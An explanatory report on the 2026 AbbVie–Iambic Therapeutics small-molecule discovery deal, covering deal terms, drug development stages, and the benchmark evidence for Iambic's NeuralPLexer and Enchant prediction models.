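# Iambic Therapeutics' drug discovery collaboration with AbbVie

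## The two companies and how drug discovery partnerships work

On 21 September 2026, the drugmaker AbbVie and Iambic Therapeutics, a San Diego company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence, announced a multi-year collaboration to discover new medicines in immunology, neuroscience and oncology. Iambic receives an upfront payment and may earn more if the research succeeds, but the companies did not disclose the amounts. The medicines are small molecules, chemical compounds that patients can often take as a pill, unlike larger biological drugs such as antibodies, which usually have to be injected or infused.

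Iambic and AbbVie have a discovery collaboration, a contract under which a technology company helps a drugmaker find new drug molecules and receives payment in stages. Large drugmakers sign many of these contracts. The announcements use the same terms, such as upfront payment, milestones and tiered royalties, and often give a total in the billions. To understand these terms and totals, readers need some idea of how long a drug takes to develop and how much can go wrong on the way.

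### Iambic

Tom Miller, the chief executive, and Fred Manby, the chief technology officer, founded Iambic, which was formerly called Entos. Its founding date is slightly uncertain. Sequoia Capital's investor profile page, *Iambic Therapeutics*, gives 2019, while Iambic (2025) gave 2020. Wu (2026), in *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*, also dates the launch to 2019 and reports that the company had since raised $462 million from private investors, before its stock market listing in October 2026 raised another $150 million. Its backers include the chipmaker Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

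Iambic has no approved drugs but is developing three of its own for cancer, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026). The most advanced, IAM1363, is in the first phase of human testing and blocks HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast and other tumours. IAM217 is meant for breast and ovarian cancers and blocks KIF18A, a protein that cells use when they divide. IAM-C1 blocks CDK2 and CDK4, two enzymes that push cells through the division cycle. Neither IAM217 nor IAM-C1 had been tested in patients by September 2026, but Iambic expected to apply for permission to start trials of both before the end of the year. The Pharma Letter's *Iambic Therapeutics* also lists an early neurological project against an undisclosed target.

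Iambic develops its own drugs and also works for other companies, including some of AbbVie's competitors. Before its deal with AbbVie, it had signed different kinds of agreements with Takeda, Lundbeck, Revolution Medicines, Jazz Pharmaceuticals and Bayer. Revolution Medicines supplies proprietary data and gets access to NeuralPLexer, Iambic's AI model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a drug molecule bound to it. Jazz is helping to test IAM1363 in combination with one of its own cancer drugs. The Takeda agreement of February 2026 is the most similar to the AbbVie deal, since both pay Iambic to help find new small molecules.

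### AbbVie

AbbVie is much larger than Iambic. *AbbVie Earnings* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 10.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and that management expects full-year revenue of $67.8 billion, nearly 150 times what private investors put into Iambic in seven years.

About half of AbbVie's revenue comes from immunology, mostly from drugs for psoriasis, arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. AbbVie (2026) reported net revenues of $16.99 billion for the second quarter, including $8.79 billion from immunology, $3.23 billion from neuroscience and $1.65 billion from oncology. Two immunology drugs, Skyrizi and Rinvoq, together accounted for 47% of the company's revenue.

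Dependence on a few drugs is a familiar problem for AbbVie. Humira, an arthritis drug that was once the world's best-selling medicine, lost its protection from cheaper copies in the United States in 2023. Its sales were still falling in the second quarter of 2026, down 36% from a year earlier to $756 million. Sales of Imbruvica, a blood cancer pill, fell 29%, enough to pull the whole oncology business into a slight decline. Skyrizi will eventually lose its protection too. Andersen forecasts that AbbVie's sales will reach $94 billion in 2032, ahead of the possible expiry of Skyrizi's patent.

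The replacements do not have to be small molecules, since Skyrizi and Humira are both antibodies, but pills are a large part of AbbVie's business. Rinvoq, Imbruvica, the leukaemia drug Venclexta, the psychiatric drug Vraylar and the migraine drugs Ubrelvy and Qulipta are all small molecules, and together they brought in about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, a third of revenue. Small molecules can get inside cells, and some can enter the brain, which antibodies mostly cannot do. This is one reason neuroscience relies on them so heavily. Patients also tend to prefer a pill to an injection. Johnson & Johnson now sells an oral drug, Icotyde, that acts on the same immune pathway as Skyrizi, although Andersen sees minimal impact on Skyrizi's psoriasis sales so far.

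### From a disease target to an approved drug

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers look for compounds that act on it, traditionally by testing a large collection of chemicals on the protein in the laboratory. The first active compounds, called hits, are nearly always poor drugs because they bind weakly or also bind to many other proteins.

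Optimisation means turning a hit into something a person could take. Chemists alter the molecule a piece at a time, make the new version, test it and repeat. This is difficult because improving one property can worsen another. A change that makes the compound bind its target more tightly may also stop it dissolving, or cause the liver to break it down within minutes. IAM1363, for example, had to block HER2 without blocking EGFR, a closely related protein that contributes to side effects when a drug hits it, and it had to enter the brain, where breast cancers often spread. Scientists often assess such properties one by one, as Robinson (2026) explains in *AbbVie and Iambic*, whereas Iambic designed its software to optimise them together. Iambic also combines the software with automated chemistry, and says it completes a round of designing, making and testing molecules every week.

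Optimisation ends when the company chooses a development candidate, the single molecule that goes forward towards human trials. The company then tests it for toxicity in animals and works out how to manufacture it. It submits those results in an investigational new drug application, or IND, which US law requires before a new drug is tested in people.

Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, typically in a few dozen people. For cancer drugs, these are usually patients rather than healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to a larger group with the disease to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and cost far more than any earlier stage. If the results are good, the company applies for approval to sell the drug, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration.

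Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly published a widely used set of average durations in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

| Stage | Length in years | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Target to first active compounds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First active compounds to a promising chemical series | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Optimisation, up to the development candidate | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Animal safety studies, up to the IND | 1.0 | 5.5 |
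| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The figures are old, and individual drugs can differ widely from them. Cancer drugs can sometimes skip a step. Iambic hopes to begin a registrational trial of IAM1363, one designed to support an application for approval, in 2027, although the drug is still in Phase 1. The table is still a good enough rough guide to the share of time each stage takes, and it shows the limit on how much time an AI discovery company can save. A discovery collaboration covers roughly the first five years. A project that started from a new target in late 2026 and ran at the average pace would reach pharmacies around 2040. Even if AI eliminated the entire early phase, the remaining eight years would run to late 2034. The collaboration is therefore unlikely to give AbbVie a replacement for Skyrizi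 in time for a patent expiry in the early 2030s.

A second reason for caution about speed is that a molecule found quickly may still take years to reach patients. When Iambic (2023) announced a $100 million financing round, it said its platform found development candidates "years faster than industry norms" and named IAM-C1 among the drugs the money would help bring into clinical development. Three years later, IAM-C1 had still not entered a trial. The delay may have nothing to do with the technology, since a small company with limited cash has to choose which drug to push first, and Iambic has had IAM1363 in patients since March 2024.

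### Why a drugmaker pays an outsider

AbbVie has a large research operation of its own, and spent about $2.3 billion, or 13.8% of revenue, on research and development in the second quarter of 2026. Robinson quotes Jonathon Sedgwick, who runs AbbVie's discovery research, as saying that the aim of the Iambic deal was to "design better molecules more efficiently and improve our probability of success". Takeda's head of research, Chris Arendt, gave much the same reasons when Iambic announced the earlier agreement, adding that the platform could bring selected projects to an IND more quickly. Both men were expressing hopes on the day of a signing, but their statements suggest that customers think they are buying a better choice of molecule as much as a faster one.

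Cost is the other part of the explanation. According to pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026), Iambic has set aside $15 million each to take IAM217 and IAM-C1 through early trials, but $75 million for mid-stage testing of IAM1363. Buying a drug late in its development costs even more. In 2026, AbbVie agreed to buy Apogee Therapeutics, whose leading antibody is in late-stage development, for about $10.9 billion. Early research is cheaper because most of it will fail, and a company with AbbVie's income can afford to fund several such projects and wait.

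In January 2025 AbbVie and Neomorph (2025) announced a collaboration on molecular glue degraders, small molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. In November 2026, two months after the Iambic deal, AbbVie signed with the German company Disco Pharmaceuticals to look for cancer drugs, specifically antibodies that bind two targets at once. AbbVie Ventures, the company's investment arm, took stakes in five new biotechnology companies in 2025, across the same three disease areas as the Iambic collaboration. Iambic is one of several suppliers, and AbbVie could lose interest in any of them without much harm to itself.

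The smaller company gets cash without selling shares, and a partner with the money and staff to run large trials and sell the resulting drugs. In return, it gives up most of the profit on any drug that works.

### Upfront payments, milestones and royalties

The contract divides the risk of failure between the two sides, and each type of payment divides it differently.

An upfront payment is due when the contract starts, whatever the research later yields. The drugmaker bears the risk of this payment, because the technology company normally keeps it even if every project fails. Some contracts add other payments that do not depend on success. Takeda, for example, also pays Iambic's research costs and a fee for access to Iambic's technology.

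A milestone payment, also called a success-based payment, is due only if a named event happens, such as the first patient receiving the drug or a regulator approving it. Until then, the technology company risks never receiving the payment. The science may fail, or the drugmaker, which usually decides whether a project continues, may drop a good molecule because a rival developed a similar drug first or its own strategy changed. The drugmaker also takes a risk because it generally pays for the trials, but it owes the milestone only after the event happens. Even the drugmaker finds these payments hard to predict. AbbVie leaves future milestones, and the cost of research it has yet to acquire, out of its profit forecasts because it says it cannot forecast them reliably.

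A royalty is a percentage of a drug's sales. It is the payment that stays uncertain longest for the technology company, because the drug has to get through every stage in the table and then sell. In a tiered royalty, the percentage changes, usually upwards, as sales pass set thresholds. As an invented example, suppose a contract paid 5% on the first $500 million of annual net sales and 8% on anything above that. A drug with $800 million in sales that year would earn the technology company $25 million on the first $500 million and $24 million on the rest, for a total of $49 million. The drugmaker takes little risk on a royalty because it pays from money it has already earned.

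News reports usually cite a deal's headline value, which is the sum of every payment it could bring, most of which depends on success. Gibney (2026), in *AbbVie busts a move with Disco in $2.5B dance*, puts the Disco agreement at up to $2.5 billion. RTTNews' *AbbVie to Collaborate with Neomorph to Develop Molecular Glue Degraders* gives up to $1.64 billion for the Neomorph agreement. Iambic (2026) said that success-based payments in its Takeda deal could exceed $1.7 billion, well over three times the total that private investors had put into the company.

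Such totals are hard to compare because companies count different things. They usually leave out royalties, which nobody can cap in advance. The Neomorph figure includes milestones and option fees, which AbbVie would pay if it chose to license a drug, but excludes the upfront payment. The Takeda figure also excludes the money that Iambic receives regardless of results. AbbVie and Iambic did not publish a total value for their agreement.

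## What AbbVie and Iambic agreed

AbbVie and Iambic announced on 21 September 2026 that they had signed a contract, according to BFM Bourse's *AbbVie s'associe à Iambic dans l'IA*. pharmaphorum wrote the next day that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The companies gave no figures and few other details. The table lists what pharmaphorum and Robinson reported, and what the companies left open.

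| Term | What the companies announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Multi-year | The number of years, and any right to extend |
| Scope | Small molecules in immunology, neuroscience and oncology | The diseases, and the proteins to target |
| Technology | Enchant v3, the new version of Iambic's model for predicting how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests, animals and people | Whether AbbVie's scientists will run it themselves |
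| Upfront payment | Iambic receives one | The amount |
| Milestone payments | AbbVie pays them only on success | The events, and the amount for each |
| Royalties | Tiered, on net sales, if a drug reaches the market | The percentages, the sales thresholds and how long AbbVie must pay |

"Multi-year" probably refers to how long the two companies will look for molecules together. The payment terms have to last much longer, since royalties might not start until around 2040.

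Royalties depend on how the contract defines net sales, which are broadly what remains after discounts, rebates and returns. In the United States, drugmakers often pay large rebates to insurers and the companies that manage drug benefits. If AbbVie sold $1 billion of a drug at list price and gave back $400 million, a 5% royalty on net sales would bring Iambic $30 million, compared with $50 million on list price. Royalties usually end in each country when the patents expire or after a fixed number of years.

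Iambic launched Enchant v3 on the day it announced the deal. AbbVie said the model offered "industry-leading prediction accuracy", but outsiders had not yet had time to check that claim. AbbVie may have tried the model privately before signing, as drugmakers often do with a supplier's software. Iambic may well release a fourth version before the collaboration ends, and the companies have not said whether AbbVie would get it.

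### What the executives hope for

Miller, Iambic's chief executive, said that the companies would look for drugs with "first-in-class and best-in-class potential". A first-in-class drug is the first to work in a particular way, and a best-in-class drug is better than others that work in the same way. Nobody can know whether a drug is the best in its class until it has been through large trials, and often not until doctors have used it for years. Finding such drugs is an ambition, and the published terms don't require Iambic to achieve it.

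He also said that the deal "reinforces Iambic's position as a leader" among companies of its kind, "supported by early clinical data". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026) reported that Iambic filed for its stock market listing on the same day, so investors were an obvious audience for this. The clinical data presumably come from IAM1363, which had been in patients since March 2024, so Iambic cannot have designed it with Enchant v3. The data are some evidence that Iambic's chemists and earlier software can produce a drug fit for human trials, but they provide little evidence about the model named in the AbbVie deal.

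Nicholas Donoghoe, AbbVie's chief business and strategy officer, said that Iambic was bringing AI tools to the company's discovery scientists. He expected that "equipping our teams with fit-for-purpose AI solutions" would speed up discovery and let AbbVie's researchers attempt more. Jonathon Sedgwick, the head of discovery research, thought that Iambic's platform, combined with the experience of AbbVie's scientists, could help them make "more precise decisions about the molecules we pursue".

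Sedgwick's aims of better molecules and a higher chance of success are at least measurable. AbbVie could count how many molecules its chemists make before they find a development candidate, or how many candidates get through Phase 1, and compare the results with its other projects. But the company did not announce a target or a baseline, so outsiders can't check the results against one. The only announced contract term tied to any of these aims is payment on success.

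The executives also described the work differently. Donoghoe talked about giving tools to AbbVie's staff, which sounds like a software licence, while Miller talked about the two companies discovering drugs together, which sounds more like a research service. The announced payments fit Miller's description better, because a company that only licenses software would normally charge a regular fee and seldom get a share of drug sales.

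Under its agreement with Takeda, Iambic both provides access to NeuralPLexer for Takeda's wider research and works on joint drug projects, using its own laboratories and software. AbbVie and Iambic announced no technology-access fee like the one Takeda pays. According to Robinson, the technology is meant to complement AbbVie's discovery teams, so scientists from both companies will probably be involved, but it is unclear which company will make and test the molecules.

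### The missing amounts

The upfront payment matters most to Iambic in the short term because it is the only announced payment that does not depend on success. AbbVie sometimes publishes such figures, as it did when it licensed an experimental pill for inflammatory bowel disease from Nxera Pharma in November 2026. *Nxera signs $1.47bn AbbVie licensing deal* (Pinching, 2026) reports an upfront payment of $100 million and up to $1.37 billion in milestones, plus tiered royalties. The upfront payment was about 7% of the headline value. Neither the amount nor the percentage is a reliable guide to Iambic's payment, because Nxera already had a molecule to license and Iambic still has to find one.

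AbbVie's agreement with Neomorph is more similar, and those companies published a maximum for the later payments but no upfront amount. AbbVie and Iambic published neither figure, possibly because the amounts were unimpressive. Iambic had publicised a possible $1.7 billion from Takeda in February, and another large total would have been useful on the day it filed for a listing. But the missing figures are weak evidence of a small deal, because AbbVie may have insisted on confidentiality, or Iambic may not have wanted its next customer to know what AbbVie paid.

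More detail is most likely to appear in Iambic's prospectus and later financial reports. US securities rules generally require a listed company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, but the company can black out sensitive terms that investors do not need, often including royalty percentages.

### Targets and exclusivity

The companies did not announce how many targets the collaboration covers. The number matters because each target is a separate chance to find a drug and usually has its own milestone payments. In another discovery agreement, AbbVie and Tentarix specified one target in oncology and one in immunology. AbbVie and Iambic named three disease areas, so the collaboration might cover at least three targets, or AbbVie might have the right to choose fewer from any of those areas.

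They also did not say who chooses the targets. In most such contracts the drugmaker proposes them, and the technology company can refuse one that it is already working on or has promised to someone else. This is a practical problem for Iambic because, within eight months, it agreed to look for drugs in overlapping areas for two competing companies. Its work for Takeda starts in oncology and in gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, and AbbVie's immunology business also includes inflammatory bowel disease. Iambic has three cancer drugs of its own as well.

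The companies have not published any exclusivity terms either, which would limit what Iambic may do for others while it works for AbbVie. If AbbVie had exclusive rights to a target, Iambic could not work on the same protein for Takeda or for itself. Exclusivity over a whole disease area would be far more restrictive, and Iambic could hardly have granted it in oncology without abandoning its own drugs and its work for Takeda. Any exclusivity therefore probably applies target by target. Such terms could still harm Iambic, particularly if AbbVie could reserve a target for years without doing much work on it.

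### Research costs, ownership and trials

AbbVie and Iambic have not disclosed who pays for the research. Takeda covers Iambic's research costs, but AbbVie and Iambic announced no such payment. If Iambic received a hypothetical $30 million upfront and had to spend $10 million a year of its own money on the work for three years, it would have nothing left unless a project reached a milestone. If AbbVie also paid for the research, Iambic would keep the $30 million.

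Nor have the companies said who will own the molecules. The owner normally controls the patents and decides who may develop and sell the drug. AbbVie has used several arrangements with other partners:

- It took an exclusive worldwide licence to Nxera's pill for inflammatory bowel disease from the start, subject to antitrust clearance.
- It has an option to license the drugs that come out of its work with Neomorph, so it can look at the results before it commits to them.
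- It has an exclusive option to acquire the Tentarix projects outright once Tentarix has chosen a development candidate.

Because Iambic would receive royalties on sales, AbbVie presumably either owns the molecules or has a right to license them. Unlike AbbVie and Neomorph, AbbVie and Iambic did not mention option fees. This may mean AbbVie has its rights from the beginning and need not pay again to take a molecule forward, but one omission from a short announcement is weak evidence.

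AbbVie will probably run and pay for the human trials, as drugmakers usually do in such deals, and Iambic's milestones would then depend on AbbVie's priorities. Contracts usually give the smaller company some protection by requiring the drugmaker to make "commercially reasonable efforts". That phrase is vague enough that companies end up in court over it, and fixed deadlines or a minimum budget would protect Iambic better. The announcement included no such commitments.

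### Data

AbbVie and Iambic have not said whether Iambic may use AbbVie's data to train its models. Permission to do so could be worth as much to an AI company as some of the cash. Drugmakers hold decades of records on molecules that failed, which are useful for training because scientists mostly publish their successes. The collaboration will also generate test results on every molecule the two companies make.

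AbbVie has good reason to be careful about letting Iambic train Enchant on its results, because the improved model could help Takeda, a competitor. If the contract forbids such training, Iambic will be paid for its work, but the work will do little to improve its main product. Possible compromises include training a separate copy of the model for AbbVie alone, or sharing measurements of general properties like solubility while keeping the most valuable structures private.

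Iambic (2025) described its deal with Revolution Medicines as a "technology-enablement collaboration", and data is openly part of the exchange. AbbVie may have agreed to something similar, but nothing in the announced terms suggests it.

### Leaving the contract, and a possible shareholding

The companies have not published the conditions for ending the agreement. Drugmakers can usually leave a discovery collaboration with a few months' notice and without giving a reason. Iambic would then lose the chance of further milestone payments on any project that AbbVie dropped. Iambic could develop or sell the unfinished molecules if the rights returned to it, but years of work may sit unused if AbbVie kept them. Contracts of this kind often also cover a takeover, since AbbVie would not want a rival to gain access to its research plans by buying Iambic.

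It is also unclear whether AbbVie owns shares in Iambic. A stake would not be unusual, because AbbVie Ventures invests in young biotechnology companies in the same three disease areas. Wu names Nexus, Catalio Capital Management, Abingworth and Illumina Ventures among the earlier backers, but not AbbVie. That list is partial, so AbbVie could still hold shares. If it did, it would profit from any rise in Iambic's share price that the contract caused, and other investors would have less reason to treat the contract as an independent judgement of the technology.

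## The AI models and laboratory work AbbVie is paying for

Iambic calls its technology a "molecular superintelligence platform". As Robinson explains, it combines two AI models, NeuralPLexer and Enchant. Iambic connects both to an automated laboratory that makes and tests new molecules. The AbbVie deal names only Enchant v3, but a drug project would probably use both models and the laboratory.

### What a molecule has to do

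The drug in a pill has to dissolve in the gut, cross the gut wall and survive a first pass through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body. Enough of it must then reach the right tissue and stay there long enough to act on its target, without disturbing too many other proteins. Many molecules that bind their target very well in a test tube fail at one of these steps.

How long a drug stays in the body depends largely on its clearance, the volume of blood the body rids of the drug each hour. The half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of the drug, is roughly 0.69 × V ÷ CL, where CL is the clearance and V is the volume through which the drug appears to spread. With a volume of 100 litres and a clearance of 10 litres an hour, the half-life is about seven hours. If the clearance doubles, the half-life falls to about three and a half hours, and patients may have to take the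 drug twice as often.

Chemists often strengthen binding by adding greasy groups of atoms, because many binding pockets are greasy too. But greasy molecules dissolve poorly, and liver enzymes tend to break them down faster. They also stick to proteins in the blood, which leaves less free drug to act on the target. Adding polar groups, whose slight electrical charges attract water, helps the molecule dissolve but can stop it from crossing membranes.

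Drugs for the brain must also cross a tight barrier formed by the cells lining its blood vessels, where pumps push many foreign molecules back into the blood. To test for this, scientists grow a layer of cells containing the best-known pump, P-glycoprotein, and compare how fast a molecule crosses in each direction, which gives the efflux ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the pump has little effect, and a high ratio means that the drug will probably enter the brain poorly. Adding polar groups to make a molecule more soluble often raises the ratio.

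If one molecule in five passed each of six such tests, and the results were independent, one in 15,625 would pass all six. The true odds are usually worse because improving one property often worsens another, so chemists would like to predict the results before making the molecules.

### NeuralPLexer

NeuralPLexer predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein and a small molecule bound together, using the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure. A chemist can use that shape to see where there is space to add atoms to the molecule, or which part of the molecule touches an amino acid that a related protein lacks. Experiments can also determine this shape, but they take time, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

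Miller, now Iambic's chief executive, developed the first version with researchers from the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia. Qiao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model*, described how it works:

1. The software converts the protein sequence and the molecule's atoms and bonds into numbers. It adds information from a language model trained on protein sequences, and a first guess at the protein's shape from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor.
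2. One part of the model predicts a contact map, a rough chart of which parts of the molecule touch which parts of the protein. It fills in the chart piece by piece, taking its earlier choices into account.
3. A second part starts with every atom in a random position and removes the randomness in small steps, using the contact map as a guide, until a detailed structure is left. This is diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

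The software also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure. Because the starting positions are random, it can produce several structures for the same protein and drug. This is useful because proteins move, and many change shape when a drug binds. AlphaFold2 gives a single shape and does not take the drug into account.

Iambic has since replaced diffusion with a related method, flow matching. In the version that Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralPLexer3*, presented, the atoms start as a loosely crumpled chain in which linked atoms are already close together. The model then works out a velocity *u* for each atom at each moment, and adding up the velocities gives the atom's position at time *t*:

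*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *u*(*s*, *x*(*s*)) d*s*

During training, the researchers take a known structure, draw a path to it from a random start, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between its velocities and those along the path. For example, an atom might start at 0 and need to reach 6 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and bonded atoms are usually one or two apart.) If the path is straight and takes one unit of time, the correct velocity is 6 throughout, and a few large steps end in the same place as many small ones. Straighter paths are one reason NeuralPLexer3 typically needs only seconds on a graphics chip for each prediction, which matters when a project has thousands of possible molecules to compare.

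Qiao and colleagues tested the model on PoseBusters, a public set of 308 proteins bound to drug-like molecules. A prediction counts as correct if the molecule's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions. A stricter score also requires the predicted structure to be physically possible, for example, with no overlapping atoms.

| Method | Information about the protein | Within 2 ångströms | Also physically possible |
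|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPLexer3 | Sequence only | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Sequence only | 80.5% | 73.1% |
| Vina, a traditional docking program | Measured structure and location of the pocket | 59.7% | Not given |
| DiffDock, an earlier AI model | Measured structure | 38.0% | Not given |

NeuralPLexer3 and DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 are equally accurate on position. Iambic's advantage is in producing physically possible structures, and amounts to about 15 of the 308 cases. The paper's text gives NeuralPLexer3's stricter score as 78.4%, but 77.9% is probably right because it matches a whole number of structures (240). That score's 95% confidence interval is 72.3% to 81.4%, and AlphaFold 3's score is just inside it. Both models beat the traditional program by about 20 percentage points despite having less information.

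The progress since 2022 is larger, with NeuralPLexer's accuracy roughly doubling. The first version placed 39.5% of molecules within 2 ångströms on an older set of structures, barely ahead of DiffDock's 38.2%. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but DiffDock scored about 38% on both.

The model does less well on unfamiliar chemistry. Qiao and colleagues also assembled 572 cases in which the pocket or the molecule differed substantially from anything in the training data, and the success rate fell to 60.7%. AbbVie should probably expect a rate closer to that, at least on projects aimed at a first-in-class drug. The confidence scores help somewhat. In the more confident half of the PoseBusters predictions, 96.7% were within 2 ångströms, which implies about 64% for the other half. A chemist can therefore rely on some predictions and pay for experiments to check the rest.

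Iambic ran all of these tests itself, and the 2025 paper's thirteen authors all work there. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers examined the methods, though reviewers seldom rerun experiments. Outsiders can run the original version of the model because its code is public. *PoseX* (2025), a comparison of AI and physics-based docking methods, included that version, which is much older than the model Iambic uses now.

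A chemist also can't tell from a correct structure how tightly the molecule binds. Mahale (2026), in a research summary in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, describes a test by Gutermuth and colleagues in which software had to pick the more potent of two molecules that bind the same pocket. Traditional docking programs did no better than comparing molecular weights. Boltz-2, an AI model from another group, did better, but a simple method that looked up the most similar known molecule beat it. Boltz-2's results may largely reflect memorized training data. The test didn't include either of Iambic's models, but the result is a reason to be wary of high scores on public data.

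### Enchant

Enchant predicts the other properties a drug needs, such as solubility, clearance and passage into the brain. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and works on sequences of small units called tokens. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, Iambic's conference abstract on version 2, describes turning chemical structures, protein sequences, test measurements and ordinary text into tokens that a single model can process. In a simplified example, a record might contain a molecule, the name of a test, the species and the result. A trained model can estimate the result from the other three.

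Iambic first pretrains Enchant on a very large collection of data, so that it learns general patterns, and then fine-tunes it on measurements from a particular project, adjusting only a small part of the model. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformer for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* (Sirumalla et al.) describes what was apparently the first Enchant. It had 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and Iambic pretrained it on 2.25 trillion tokens from 15 kinds of data. Enchant v3 has 41 billion parameters and covers more than 6,000 molecular properties. Iambic pretrained it on 4.5 trillion tokens from 16 kinds of data, including medical images, clinical trials and measurements of how the body handles drugs. The number of parameters has grown about 41-fold while the number of tokens has only doubled, perhaps because good data on drugs are harder to get than computing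 power.

Iambic mixes so many sources mainly because human data are scarce. A laboratory can test thousands of molecules for solubility, but only a small fraction of them will ever be tested in people. Iambic hopes that a model can learn from the plentiful tests to predict the results of the rare ones. Its *Enchant whitepaper* reported some evidence for this, using a public dataset of about 500 drugs with known human half-lives. For *Enchant v2* (2025), Iambic trained the model on the human half-lives of only about 25 of these drugs. As Iambic added laboratory and animal data, the model became better at ranking the other drugs by half-life, and it overtook competing models trained on all the human data. With the full human training set, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true values, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relationship.

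This is probably the most useful result for AbbVie, since drugmakers want to know a drug's half-life in people and cannot measure it until Phase 1. A correlation of 0.74 is good enough to help choose between molecules, but many individual predictions will be noticeably wrong. Such a dataset also consists mostly of molecules that were good enough to give to people, and a chemist's early ideas are usually worse.

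Iambic compared Enchant v2 with Enchant v1 and with TxGemma, Google DeepMind's public model for drug research. Enchant v2 outperformed both on every property in a dataset from the drugmaker Biogen covering solubility, clearance by liver enzymes, binding to blood proteins and the efflux ratio. On Kinase200, a test of predicting how strongly molecules block about 200 kinases (a family of enzymes that includes many cancer targets), the median correlation with experimental results was 0.69 for Enchant v2, 0.61 for Enchant v1 and 0.55 for TxGemma. Squaring these correlations suggests that the models explained roughly 48%, 37% and 30% of the variation, respectively.

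The comparison was reasonably fair because all three models were trained and tested on the same molecules, and Iambic fine-tuned TxGemma using DeepMind's published instructions. But Iambic chose the tests, and TxGemma is only one competitor. A simpler model built for a single property can be hard to beat when there is plenty of data.

Iambic also says that Enchant works well with very little data, as is typical at the start of a new project. In one case, the general model was given results for only 12 molecules in a test on breast cancer cells, and its predictions for other molecules had a correlation of 0.45 with the measurements. By contrast, *KERMT*, a study of a different pretrained model, reports better predictions of drug properties when there were at least 2,000 data points for training. Both results can be right because the models differ, but AbbVie cannot take an advantage on small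 datasets for granted.

### The claim about clearance

Iambic claims that version 2 can predict how fast the body clears a drug more accurately than a laboratory test can. The usual test measures how quickly a molecule disappears when mixed with liver cells. In one of Iambic's projects, this test's results did not match what happened in rats. Iambic fine-tuned Enchant on a small number of rat measurements and a larger number of laboratory ones, then used it to separate molecules that rats cleared quickly from those they cleared slowly.

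Enchant had an AUC of 0.70, while the liver-cell test had an AUC of 0.35. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen fast-clearing molecule above a randomly chosen slow-clearing one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the liver-cell test did worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.65, close to Enchant's score.

Iambic also picked this project because the test was failing, so the result is weak evidence about projects where the test works. Enchant had the further advantage of being trained on rat data. Training a simple statistical model on the same data would have been a better comparison, because it would have shown how much of the gain came from Enchant itself.

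The conference abstract gives different figures, perhaps from another set of molecules. Enchant scored 0.74 and the laboratory measurements scored 0.51, which is again no better than guessing. When Iambic (2025) announced the model, it limited the claim to "some cases", and the evidence supports about that much. A model that works when the standard test fails is still useful, because a project can lose months when its main test is misleading. But the result was in rats, and clearance often differs in people.

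### What version 3 adds

The figures Iambic published for Enchant v3 mostly describe the model's size. Iambic called it an "architectural leap", but neither Robinson's nor pharmaphorum's account of the launch includes a test score, so the version 2 results are the best available guide to what AbbVie is getting.

Version 3 is probably better than version 2. When Iambic trained models of increasing size, their average score across many tasks rose predictably with the computing power used, and Robinson lists the same pattern among the features of version 3. It is less clear how much this helps a chemist, because the average can rise through gains on properties that were already easy to predict, while predictions of others, such as toxicity in people, hardly improve. If AbbVie did try the model before signing, a good test would have been to have it predict unpublished results from AbbVie's own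 finished projects.

### One molecule through the laboratory

Iambic pairs its models' predictions with a laboratory that it says can make thousands of different compounds a week in tiny amounts, test them and feed the results back into the models. Drug chemists call this the design-make-test-analyse cycle. At many companies, one cycle takes several weeks because chemists make molecules one at a time and often send them elsewhere for testing.

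As an invented example, suppose AbbVie wants a pill that blocks an enzyme in the brain, and the best molecule so far, A, binds fairly well but cannot get past the pumps. NeuralPLexer predicts how A sits in the enzyme, with one polar group pointing out of the pocket and touching nothing. Removing that group should barely weaken the binding and might help the molecule enter the brain. The software proposes several hundred variants without the group, and Enchant predicts the properties of each. The chemists choose fifty to make, including molecule B.

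The laboratory makes and tests B. Binding is measured as the concentration needed to block half of the enzyme's activity, so a lower figure means stronger binding.

| Property | Goal | A, measured | B, predicted | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding (nanomolar) | Below 10 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Efflux ratio | Below 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Half-life with liver enzymes (minutes) | Above 60 | 25 | 70 | 65 |
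| Solubility (micromolar) | Above 50 | 90 | 60 | 20 |

B can probably enter the brain and lasts long enough, but it barely dissolves, which Enchant did not predict. The polar group had been keeping A soluble. Iambic adds the results for B and the other 49 molecules to the training data and fine-tunes Enchant again, as it does every week. In the next round, the model should be better at predicting poor solubility in this family of molecules. The chemists might then try a smaller polar group somewhere else, hoping it does not bring back the pumping problem.

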